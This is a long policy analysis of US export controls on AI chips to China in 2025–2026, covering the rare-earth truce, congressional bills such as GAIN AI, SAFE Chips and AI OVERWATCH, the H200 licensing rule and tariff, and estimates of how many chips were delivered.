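The main reason was probably China's control over minerals. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, and Global Rift notes that dysprosium and terbium, both still under the April 2025 licensing system, are critical for strong magnets in electric vehicles, wind turbines and missiles. The International Energy Agency warned that China's controls could put $6.5 trillion a year of production at risk, according to ANI's *US Presses China on Rare Earths Ahead of Trump-Xi Meeting* (2026). That figure is the value of output that depends on these materials. The likely loss from a cutoff would be smaller, but still far larger than the cost of leaving the affiliates rule suspended.

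Licensing also lets China choose how severely to retaliate. It can slow approvals for a few weeks without announcing anything, or restore the October controls and threaten factories around the world. This range makes its threats more believable than if it could retaliate only by doing great damage to its own exporters.

Washington seems unlikely to have suspended the rule without the truce, because BIS officials wanted it for its own sake. Landon Heid, Trump's choice to run export licensing, told the Senate in April 2025 that a 50% rule would be a "simple fix," according to Kharon. Matt Axelrod, who ran export enforcement at BIS under Biden, had also complained about the lack of one. BIS wrote in September 2025 that the old approach did not adequately protect national security, but returned to it six weeks later.

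The suspension is better evidence for Beijing than the return of chip design software that summer, because Washington may have imposed the software ban only to trade it away. This time Washington gave up, at least temporarily, a control that officials from both parties valued, and it kept the suspension in place through a year of complaints about Chinese deliveries.

### From a truce to a deal that lasts years

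The truce was still easier to promise than chip relief would be. Each side suspended measures only weeks old, and American export controls on Chinese subsidiaries went back to roughly where they had been in early September 2025. A chips-for-limits deal would require Washington to loosen controls it has been building since 2022.

China's side of the truce was also easy to undo. If the affiliates rule returns, China can restore its mineral controls and will have lost little by waiting. Compute limits would be harder to undo, because China could not make up for the AI models it had not trained or take back what it had told inspectors about its data centers. A mutual expiry date is fair only if both sides can return to roughly where they started.

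One kept year should raise Beijing's estimate of p, the chance that a deal survives a given year, but by a limited amount. Suppose a Chinese planner begins with no idea of p and treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n kept years and no broken ones, the planner's average estimate is

(n + 1) / (n + 2).

It starts at 50%, rises to 67% after one year and reaches 75% after two, which is the break-even point in the earlier example. The planner would also have to discount these figures, because they come from a promise that was easier to keep.

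The short renewal is a worse sign. If each renewal has a 95% chance of success, a deal that needs one renewal a year has a 95% chance of surviving the year, while a deal that needs six has about a 74% chance (0.95⁶). The real difference would be smaller, since less can go wrong in two months than in twelve. But each government can also use every deadline to make demands, as Greer did the day after the Shenzhen meeting.

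Short terms do let each side respond within weeks if the other cheats, so neither risks much by cooperating. That suits trade in soybeans and magnets, which buyers use soon after they arrive. Short terms are a poor fit for chips, because manufacturing an order may take more than two months, and a company that builds a data center needs to know whether it can keep expanding and repairing it for years.

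Another problem is that Washington promised in the truce to suspend only one export rule. BIS could still issue others, including the November 2026 rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A chip deal would need to bar new measures that take back the same relief in another form. Otherwise, Beijing could receive every license it was promised and still lose access to computing power.

Beijing would have more to lose by carrying out its rare-earth threat to protect chip relief than by doing so to protect the truce. If Washington revoked chip licenses and China cut off minerals in response, the affiliates rule and higher tariffs would probably return. Washington might therefore break a small part of a chip deal, such as by delaying some licenses, and expect China to put up with it.

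The promise also may not outlast the people who made it. Ng reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge." Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a five-year chip deal signed in early 2027 would depend on his successor for its last three years.

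## Late 2025: Congress tries and fails to write chip limits into law

Trump could reopen H20 sales and suspend the affiliates rule in 2025 because Congress had left such decisions to the executive branch. That autumn, members of both parties tried to take away some of this freedom. Their main chance was the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense bill that Congress has passed every year since 1961. Members like to attach measures to it that might not pass alone. The Senate's version restricted chip sales to China, but the version Trump signed on December 18 did not.

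### What the three bills would have done

On September 2, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, filed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act as an amendment to the defense bill. In November they introduced it again as a separate bill, the *GAIN AI Act of 2025*, with two more sponsors from each party.

The November text gave American buyers priority but did not ban chip sales to China. Suppose it were law and Nvidia wanted to sell 10,000 H200s to a Chinese cloud company.

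1. Nvidia publishes a notice and gives American buyers at least 15 business days to ask for the chips.
2. If an American company asks for 4,000 of them, it has another 15 business days to take real steps toward buying them.
3. Nvidia certifies that it has no backlog of American orders for the H200 or for comparable chips made in a similar way. It also certifies that it doesn't foresee the sale causing a backlog, or cutting production for American customers, in the following 12 months, and that it isn't offering foreign buyers better terms.
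4. BIS must deny the license if the certification is missing. If Nvidia supplies it, BIS can still say no.

The two waiting periods could take six weeks, but the backlog test would be harder to pass. A single documented American order that Nvidia could not fill within normal delivery times would count as a backlog, and an unfilled order for Blackwell chips might block H200 exports. Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025) describes the effect as close to a ban.

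On December 4, Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced a simpler bill with four colleagues. The *SAFE Chips Act of 2025* would require the Commerce Department to deny every application to send covered chips to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. In *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips ACT*, Ricketts's office presented the bill as writing the Trump administration's own limits into law. The bill's thresholds fit that description. They were 2,400 for total processing performance and 4,100 gigabytes a second for memory bandwidth, so the H20, at about 2,370 and 4,000, would apparently have stayed just outside the ban.

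The text sets no end date for the ban, though The Jerusalem Post and other outlets reported that it would last 30 months. After 30 months, Commerce could redefine the covered chips. To do so, it would need a majority vote of the committee that manages the Entity List and would have to brief two congressional committees 30 days ahead on how the change would affect China's AI companies and military. A later administration could therefore shrink the ban to very little, but the ban would continue if the administration did nothing.

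Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the *RESTRICT Act* (2025) on the day Trump signed the defense bill. It would also have required BIS to deny licenses for China. It defined the covered chips mainly by how BIS had classified them on January 1, 2025, before Trump took office, so BIS could not have avoided the ban by reclassifying a chip.

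| Bill | Data center chips covered | Sales to China | Duration | Presidential waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | The H20 and anything stronger | Only after American buyers | No end date; BIS can add chips after 36 months | None |
| SAFE Chips Act | Chips stronger than the H20 | Denied | No end date; Commerce can redefine the chips after 30 months | None |
| RESTRICT Act | Chips controlled on January 1, 2025, and their equivalents | Denied | Five years; BIS can redefine the chips after 24 months | None |

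If the SAFE Chips Act or the RESTRICT Act had become law, a president who wanted to trade advanced chips for compute limits would first have had to persuade Congress to change the law, whereas even the Jackson–Vanik amendment had a presidential waiver. The GAIN AI Act would have allowed some sales, but Washington could not have promised Beijing a fixed number of chips by a fixed date, because the supply would have depended on what American companies ordered in the meantime.

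### Into the Senate's bill and out of the final one

Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Jack Reed, its senior Democrat, backed the GAIN AI Act, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025). The act went into a package of amendments that Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) describes as noncontroversial. The Senate approved Wicker's overall amendment by unanimous consent on October 9 and then passed the defense bill 77 to 20. No senator blocked the chip measure, but because the 77 votes were for the whole defense bill, it is unclear how many senators would have voted for the measure alone.

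The House had passed its own defense bill a month earlier without the measure. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, had drafted a matching amendment to the House bill.

The White House was already trying to have the measure removed in September, when Sacks urged Senate Republicans to drop it. According to the law firm Akin's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), the administration was concerned that the measure would undermine its plan to flood world markets with American technology and conflict with recent deals on chip sales to China. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that by November the White House's legislative staff had joined the effort and officials were calling lawmakers, including House Majority Leader Steve Scalise.

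The companies split by whether they sell or buy chips. Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the measure. Microsoft and Amazon, which buy Nvidia's chips in huge quantities, supported it. They had another reason to do so, because the November text would also have let approved American companies send chips without a license to data centers they controlled abroad, outside China and other embargoed countries. To qualify, a company would have had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States.

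Huang came to the Capitol on December 3 and told reporters outside the House speaker's office that he was there to "answer questions about AI." Bloomberg reported the same day that the measure had been dropped, in a story Transport Topics carried under the title *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*.

The two chambers never set up a formal committee to reconcile their bills. Instead, leaders of the two armed services committees negotiated a common text and released it on December 8, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026). As a result, there was no public vote on removing the chip measure. Wicker and Reed had supported the measure, so its removal was probably a concession to the House or the White House.

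The chip limits more likely failed because the White House opposed them than because the House had never adopted them. The House had also never adopted a proposal to limit American investment in Chinese technology, as Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025) points out, but investment limits survived into the final law. Bloomberg called the outcome a lobbying win for Nvidia, but the White House wanted the same thing, so it's hard to say how much the company achieved by itself.

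The GAIN AI Act did not become law, but in July 2026 the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) stated that the administration had put the bill's core principles into its January rule on H200 sales. Banks had an obvious interest in saying this. If he was right, though, Beijing has to watch even failed bills, because the executive branch may borrow conditions from them when it relaxes controls.

### The arguments for and against

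Supporters of the GAIN AI Act first argued that advanced AI chips were scarce. The September amendment, printed in the Congressional Record's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), stated that demand for the chips "far exceeds the supply" and that American buyers were waiting many months. Chips made for China were also taking up factory capacity that could have served Americans. Warren argued in the Senate Banking Committee's *Statement by Senator Elizabeth Warren on Senate Passage* that startups and small businesses should not have to wait behind China's technology giants.

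They also argued on national security grounds that advanced chips could strengthen China's military as well as its economy. Ricketts credited the American lead in AI largely to dominance in computing power. The September amendment included a nonbinding declaration that Washington should deny licenses for chips scoring 4,800 or above, even if no American buyer wanted them. The November bill omitted that declaration.

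CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI*, by the trade lawyer Thomas Howell, summarizes the opposing case well. Howell argued that the measure was protectionist because it would ration chips too weak to threaten American security, such as those Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. He said it would also reduce American chipmakers' revenue and market share and encourage foreign buyers to design American technology out of their products. He quoted Sacks's warning that "excessive bureaucratic delays are a gift for Huawei."

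Howell also denied that there was a shortage. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had said in July that there were "more than enough chips" for the next couple of years, and Nvidia said it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones.

These two objections don't fit together well. If no American buyer was waiting, Nvidia could have certified that fairly easily, and the measure would have meant little more than paperwork and a few weeks' delay. If the measure would have stopped most sales to China, that was probably because Americans wanted the same chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Letter re GAIN AI Act 9.5.25* (2025) partly answers this by saying that companies would find the requirements "impossible to comply with as a practical matter." A company that sells millions of chips will nearly always have a late order somewhere, even in a well-supplied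 market.

The argument about market share had a different weakness. Chinese officials were discouraging purchases of Nvidia's chips that autumn, so the company might have lost much of the Chinese market whatever Congress did.

The two sides disagreed about whether presidential flexibility was a good thing. A president who cannot license chips has nothing to offer Beijing in exchange for compute limits or rare earths. But the sponsors were worried about what Trump might offer. He had suggested he was open to selling China a weakened Blackwell, and Nvidia was developing one, the B30A, which would have been stronger than the H100, according to MacKenzie in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*. Fedasiuk (2025), in *The White House Risks Squandering Its Own AI Leadership*, called the White House's opposition "one of the more baffling policy reversals" of Trump's second term, since the administration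 had otherwise been clear about using American technology as an instrument of policy.

### Why the failure cuts two ways

The president could still deliver on a promise to relax chip controls, which was good news for Beijing. Within days of the measure's removal, Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales, which both the SAFE Chips Act and the RESTRICT Act would have made illegal. The White House had also shown that it would fight to keep its freedom to allow chip sales to China, even against senior Republican senators.

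Beijing can also learn from these events who in Washington would defend a deal. Nvidia could not stop the H20 ban, which the White House wanted, but it was on the winning side in December, when the White House agreed with it. The protection that Schultz and Weingast described may therefore be strongest when a promise is already fairly safe. When chips are scarce, some of the largest American technology companies gain from keeping them away from Chinese buyers, so a shortage could turn more of the industry against a deal.

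Many members of Congress wanted to limit the president's power to relax chip controls, which was bad news for Beijing. The SAFE Chips Act soon had ten sponsors, five from each party, according to BillTrack50. The RESTRICT Act is weaker evidence of bipartisan agreement, since AIP's *Restoring Export and Security Trade Restrictions for Integrated Circuit Technologies (RESTRICT) Act* lists 15 Democratic cosponsors and no Republicans. Sponsorship also doesn't show that a bill has majority support. But the sponsors of the GAIN AI Act included Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, and Tom Cotton, who had organized the 2015 letter to Iran's leaders.

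If the measure had stayed in the defense bill, Trump might not have been able to block it with a veto. The final bill passed the House by 312 votes to 112 and the Senate by 77 to 20, both above the two-thirds needed to override him. Some Republicans would have switched sides to support a veto, but Congress had already overridden Trump on a defense bill once, in January 2021. He did not face that risk in 2025 because negotiators took the measure out before the final votes.

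He would need that protection again every year, because the sponsors can keep trying and have to succeed only once. If a measure like these had a 15% chance of getting into each year's defense bill, the chance of it staying out four years in a row would be 0.85⁴, or about 52%. Once enacted, the GAIN AI Act or the SAFE Chips Act would remain law until Congress repealed it, and the president could veto the repeal.

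The H200 decision prompted a new bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, before the end of December, and a year later it was one of three chip-control bills in the House's final defense text, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

A statutory ban would have forced a president to bring any chips-for-limits deal to Congress. That could have helped Beijing because, by Martin's argument, congressional approval would have made the US promise more credible, but the deal would also have been much harder to get.

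## December 2025 to November 2026: H200 sales approved, and what was delivered

On December 8, 2025, days after Congress dropped the GAIN AI Act from the defense bill, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China. Nvidia earned nothing from the decision for months, then sold about $2.4 billion of licensed chips in a single quarter. By mid-November 2026 it had stopped shipping them. The sales understate how much Washington did to keep its promise, because by November hundreds of thousands of H200s had reached Hong Kong and Beijing was refusing to let most of them into the mainland.

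### What Trump announced

Trump wrote on social media that he had informed Xi, that Xi had responded positively, and that 25% would go to the United States. AMD and Intel could sell on similar terms, but Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips stayed off limits. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes the arrangement as negotiated by the two governments, and also credits months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive.

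Trump's approval of H200 sales was the largest relaxation of the chip controls since 2022. He asked for money in return but named no Chinese concession, such as a limit on how much compute China could build. That makes it harder to trade chips for such a limit later, because Beijing has little reason to accept one in exchange for a chip it can already buy. Washington would have to offer something better or first block H200 sales again.

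### The conditions in the January rule

BIS turned the announcement into a rule on January 15, 2026. To qualify for case-by-case review, a sale had to meet several conditions:

- **Performance.** The chip had to score below 21,000 for total processing performance and have less than 6,500 gigabytes a second of memory bandwidth. The H200 is at about 15,800 and 4,800.
- **Volume.** Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of the exporter's shipments of the same chip to customers in the United States.
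- **American supply.** The exporter had to certify that the sale would not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory in the United States had to confirm the chip's performance before it went to China.
- **Customer checks.** The buyer had to screen its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely, and keep military and intelligence users out.

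The volume condition makes it hard to promise Beijing a fixed number of chips, because China's allowance depends on how many American customers receive. If American customers had received 1.6 million H200s, Nvidia could send China up to 800,000. But Americans were already moving to newer chips, and once they stop buying the H200, the ceiling for China stops rising. Beijing could do everything asked of it and still run out of allowance because American cloud companies had ordered newer chips instead.

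BIS would also learn a fair amount from the customer checks about who uses Chinese data centers. Pauly's point that complying gives away information therefore applies even without a compute agreement.

### How a tariff collected the 25%

To avoid the legal objections to the H20 arrangement, the administration this time charged the chips on their way into the United States.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip sold to China would not normally pass through the United States. The testing condition required each chip to go there first. On January 14, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow range of chips that included the H200, using a 1962 law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. Chips for American data centers were exempt, so the tariff fell mostly on chips passing through the country. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) describes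 collecting the tariff as the purpose of routing the chips through the United States.

The tariff has a stronger legal basis than the H20 deal, though a critic could still call it an export tax in disguise. It was also more likely to raise money, because an importer owes a tariff when the goods arrive. If customs valued the chips at their sale price, the $2.4 billion of sales would have raised about $600 million.

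The importer also owes the 25% tariff before anyone knows whether Beijing will admit the chips. The US government could therefore collect the tariff on chips that never reach a Chinese data center, and Nvidia or its customer would bear the loss.

### Eight months of approvals

Beijing blocked the chips at first. Reuters reported in mid-January that Chinese customs officers had told import agents that H200s could not enter. Two weeks later it reported that Beijing had approved several hundred thousand, mainly for ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, and that DeepSeek had permission too. The approvals came with conditions, some of which officials were still working out.

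The H200s were not delivered. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million by April, but in May Nvidia still had no revenue from the licenses.

By then Washington had approved sales to about ten Chinese companies. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) lists Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com among them and puts the limit at 75,000 chips per buyer. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, at some point pressed BIS staff to speed up the H200 approvals.

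In July the licenses covered a wider group of buyers, but deliveries remained negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Stan reports that an American trade official said there had been very few deliveries to the mainland and Hong Kong combined.

By then Beijing was moving from blocking H200 purchases to rationing them. That month, officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training AI models, the job Chinese chips did worst. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) recounts this report and adds that total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. Beijing wanted companies to favor Chinese chips for inference, the work of running finished models.

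ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August. China was issuing import licenses case by case, and most of the chips the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. James puts the US allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company, more than Stan's figure.

Hong Kong was of little use as an alternative. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* points out that the city can't power the chips. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 of them would need about 420 megawatts, not counting cooling and the rest of the servers.

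### How many chips arrived

On September 19 Stan wrote that Chinese customs was still blocking the H200s that Washington had licensed. The article was right that large shipments were not getting through, but its headline, that no chips had shipped, was wrong, or at least out of date, since ByteDance and Tencent had taken deliveries a month earlier.

Nvidia gave the first firm figure on November 17, when Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, told investors that the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on October 25. Hopper is the generation of chips that includes the H200.

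She didn't give a number of chips, but prices allow a rough estimate. By late October, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times the price a year earlier. That earlier price was roughly $38,000 a chip, including the rest of the server. Nvidia's price was presumably lower, perhaps $25,000. At those prices, $2.4 billion would buy between 63,000 and 96,000 chips.

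That fits the other evidence fairly well. One of AsiaOne's sources said that several major internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months. If "several" means four or five, that is 40,000 to 50,000 chips, and smaller quantities came in through intermediaries. So probably tens of thousands of licensed H200s, and no more than 100,000, had reached Chinese users by November. Even 100,000 would be only 5% of the 2 million that companies had reportedly ordered.

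Two people told Reuters in early November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. At $25,000 each, those chips would be worth $15 billion, more than six times Nvidia's sales to China for the quarter. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of them as sold, or the sources may have been wrong about the number. If the number is roughly right, nearly all of these chips arrived after July, when the American official had counted very few in Hong Kong or on the mainland.

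Where the chips stopped also affects whether the United States can claim to have delivered them. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, as Morrison Foerster notes, so BIS would consider a chip in a Hong Kong warehouse already exported, even though the Chinese AI company waiting for it has received nothing. A deal that promised a number of chips would need to specify where to count them.

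### Nvidia stops shipping

Kress told investors on the same call that Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper products to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

There are several plausible reasons why Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China. Beijing was refusing large imports, so more chips would only have added to the stockpile. Huang, who had argued for sales to China for years, had resigned the week before over allegations that included an affair with a suspected Chinese spy. BIS had released its rule on foreign data centers a day earlier. Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls, whose new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace," according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite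 US Approval* (2026).

Technopolis News interprets the halt as Nvidia's decision to stop testing Washington's patience. That may be true, but Nvidia was also giving up less than it appears. Kress said demand for newer chips was strong enough that overall revenue would not suffer.

The sales stopped eleven months after Trump's announcement and about three months after the first deliveries, although nobody in Washington had announced that the licenses were being revoked. A license permits Nvidia to sell to China but doesn't oblige it to, and a company with many other customers may decide that Chinese sales aren't worth the trouble. Beijing would therefore need, besides a reliable president, either a supplier with a reason to keep selling or a promise from Washington about chip deliveries rather than licenses.

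### Which government held the chips back

Both governments limited the number of H200s. Companies ordered 2 million. Washington allowed perhaps 750,000 (ten buyers at 75,000 each), so it blocked about 1.25 million, and Beijing blocked most of the rest. By this crude count, Washington seems responsible for well over half of the shortfall.

This is misleading, because a chip has to pass both limits, so only the tighter one matters at any given time:

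chips delivered ≤ the smallest of (orders, US allowance, Chinese allowance).

With the reported figures of 2 million, 750,000 and 200,000, that is 200,000. What would have happened if only one government had dropped its limit?

| Who drops its limit | Most H200s that could have reached the mainland |
|---|---|
| Neither | 200,000 |
| Washington only | 200,000 |
| Beijing only | 750,000 to 1 million |
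| Both | More than 2 million |

By this test, Beijing was responsible for the shortfall from the summer on, because deliveries would have changed little even if Washington had removed all its conditions in July.

Responsibility for the delay in the months before that is more evenly divided. Washington took about five weeks to write the rule and, as far as is known, did not approve the main buyers until spring. No one could have received a licensed chip in that time, even if Chinese customs had cleared every shipment. But customs was not clearing any, so faster licensing might only have caused the pile-up in Hong Kong sooner.

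The Chinese figure of 200,000 is uncertain because it comes from a single press report. Real demand may also have been well below 2 million, because companies that expect rationing tend to order more than they need. Demand was still large, or server prices would not have tripled. Reuters also reported in October that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that needs no license.

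Beijing may have held back to help its own chip industry. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather create demand for that industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. As with the H20, fear of another American reversal could be part of that preference. If so, Washington's earlier behavior and the bills in Congress that would end the licenses caused some of the shortfall that the table assigns to Beijing. The July guidance suggests that Beijing wanted enough American chips to train models but not so many that Huawei lost its customers, which would make g, Beijing's gain from American chips, positive but limited.

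The H200 case slightly raises p, the chance that Washington keeps a promise. Trump said he would allow the sales, BIS wrote the rule within weeks, and the licenses were apparently still valid when Nvidia stopped using them. But there were no large deliveries, so we don't know how long Washington would have tolerated them.

### What the three summits covered

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. None of the reported outcomes included a limit on compute or any new chip relief.

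At the Beijing summit in May, the US and China discussed working together on shared AI safety standards but signed nothing on AI. According to Stan, the US trade representative said afterward that chip export controls had not come up. The White House said the two presidents agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability."

On June 4, three weeks after that summit began, China's commerce ministry objected to a US Commerce Department move to close what the department called regulatory loopholes in the chip industry. Ministry spokesperson He Yongqian accused the United States of repeatedly abusing export controls in the name of national security and disrupting the global chip supply chain, according to Global Times' *China urges US to correct erroneous practices* (2026). She urged Washington to correct its practices and stop discriminating against China. Her statement was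 milder than the ministry's reply to the Huawei guidance a year before, and she announced no countermeasure.

AsiaOne's *China, US agree to $38b tariff cut, AI dialogue during Xi visit* (2026) reports that at the Washington summit in September, besides setting up the AI dialogue and the incident channel, the leaders agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," and that Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the new term. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs. But Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thought the emphasis on working-level talks and crisis management was an effort to make the stability between the two countries last, rather than leave it to the leaders' personal relationship.

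In November Washington again tightened its controls close to a summit, when BIS released the data center rule three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the agreement on military AI came out of this meeting. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) relays an NBC interview in which Trump said that he and Xi also wanted "at least minimum guardrails" for superintelligence but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant. It also reports that he opposed strong regulation to control or suppress the technology and said he would not allow it.

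That last remark is a problem for the more ambitious proposals, which would cap American training runs as well as Chinese ones. Trump might find a cap on China alone easier to accept, but Beijing is unlikely to agree to one, and the talks so far give no sign that either president has suggested it. Chips and AI safety have mostly gone through separate channels. Trump approved H200 sales as a trade matter, while the AI dialogue concerns risks, benefits and incidents. George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, told Ng in Shenzhen that farm trade was more straightforward than AI and chip controls, and that both sides might prefer to start with something easy.

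## 2026: Congress moves to cancel chip licenses

Nvidia's H200 licenses were apparently still valid when the company stopped using them in November 2026, but Congress was already close to limiting what BIS could license. The AI OVERWATCH Act, first introduced in December 2025, would have ended every existing license to sell advanced AI chips to China. The final text of the fiscal 2027 defense bill, which a senior House Republican released on December 8, includes a version of the act. Neither chamber had voted on that text as of December 9. If the bill becomes law, a president who wants to offer Beijing Nvidia's Blackwell chips in the following 18 months will first have to go back to Congress.

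### What the act would do to a license

Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) on December 18 with six other Republicans. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) followed in April with three sponsors from each party, including Banks and Warren. The two bills treat existing licenses in much the same way. Under the Senate version, Nvidia would face these steps if it wanted to keep selling H200s to a Chinese cloud company:

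1. Its current license ends on the day the act becomes law. BIS doesn't have to find that Nvidia or the buyer did anything wrong.
2. BIS rejects every new application within one business day. This continues until 14 days after the Commerce Department sends Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy."
3. Nvidia applies again. BIS sends the application, the proposed license and several certifications to one committee in each chamber, then waits at least 30 days before approving the sale. If it sends them between July 10 and September 7, it waits 60 days.
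4. BIS can then issue the license. Other sales need their own licenses, because the act forbids BIS to issue a general one.

Neither bill sets a deadline for the strategy. If Commerce delivered it in a week, BIS could approve the first new license 44 days later (14 + 30). But the Senate bill also calls for an assessment of Chinese chip production in fiscal years 2026 and 2027, and fiscal 2027 ends in September 2027. An administration that disliked the sales could reasonably wait for the full data. The strategy requirement could therefore halt new licenses for seven weeks or for a year or more, depending on who runs the Commerce Department.

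The certifications might be the harder obstacle. BIS would have to certify that the license includes enforceable ways to ensure that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence or surveillance capabilities, even indirectly. Chinese law requires companies to assist the security services, and the bill would require BIS to explain how the license conditions address that obligation. An official could struggle to sign this certification honestly for any large Chinese technology company.

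BIS would also have to certify that the sale won't harm the American lead over China in total installed computing power. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute and China will have 20 next year without American chips. If Nvidia sells China another 5, the American lead falls from 5 times to 4 times, and BIS can't truthfully certify the sale. But if China accepts a ceiling of 15 units, including those 5, in return for the sale, the lead rises to 6.7 times. A compute limit that inspectors could check would give BIS a good reason to certify a sale, although nobody seems to have written the clause with that in mind.

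### Why a vote in Congress would rarely block a sale

The House bill also lets Congress block a particular license by enacting a joint resolution within the 30-day waiting period. In practice, the president would keep most of the control over sales because of a 1983 Supreme Court case, *INS v. Chadha*, although Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* describes this power as giving Congress ultimate control.

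The immigration service suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa. The law then let either chamber of Congress overturn such a decision, and the House did so in 1975. The Supreme Court ruled that the House had effectively made law by itself. Under the Constitution, a measure that changes someone's legal rights must pass both chambers and then go to the president. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Congress later rewrote the Jackson–Vanik procedure to fit this rule.

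A president whose own officials had approved a chip sale would normally veto a resolution against it, and Congress would have to override the veto before the 30-day waiting period ended. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act on a bill, so both chambers would need to pass the resolution within about 18 days to be sure of his answer in time, and sooner to leave time for an override.

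Congress has long had a similar power over arms sales but has never stopped a sale with it. In 2019 it passed three resolutions to block sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Trump vetoed all three, and the Senate failed to override him.

The Senate bill has no joint resolution but adds a flat ban on the strongest chips, which the original House bill lacked. In June 2026 Mast offered a revised version of the House bill as an amendment to the House defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Prints 119–33* (2026) kept the joint resolution, dropped the fast-track procedures for passing it, and copied the Senate's ban. The ban matters more to Beijing than the joint resolution because the president can't preserve a sale by vetoing a resolution if the law already forbids the license.

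### Where the H20, H200 and Blackwell fall

Under the Senate bill, BIS may license a "covered" chip after completing the steps above, but must deny every license for a "restricted" one.

A chip is covered if its total processing performance is at least 4,800, or if it meets one of several lower tests. One of these covers any data center chip based on memory bandwidth alone, if it is at least 1,400 gigabytes a second. A covered chip is restricted if its total processing performance is at least 21,000, or if its total processing performance is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 21. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimeters.

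The calculation for Nvidia's chips uses their speed on 8-bit numbers. The B200 is a standard Blackwell chip, and its area is approximate.

| Chip | Trillions of operations a second × 8 bits | Score ÷ area | Memory, gigabytes a second | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 | 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9 | 4,000 | Covered |
| H200 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4 | 4,800 | Covered |
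| B200 | 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 | 36,000 ÷ 1,600 = 22.5 | 8,000 | Restricted |

The H20 stays under every processing limit and is covered only because of its fast memory. Neither processing test restricts the H200, though its density comes close to the limit. The bill's score limit of 21,000 is also the ceiling in BIS's January rule, so the bill would put the administration's own limit into law.

The density test prevents companies from evading the score limit by selling smaller chips. A B200 consists of two large pieces of silicon. If Nvidia sold a chip with only one of them, the score would fall to 18,000, below the limit, but the area would also halve, so the density would still be 22.5.

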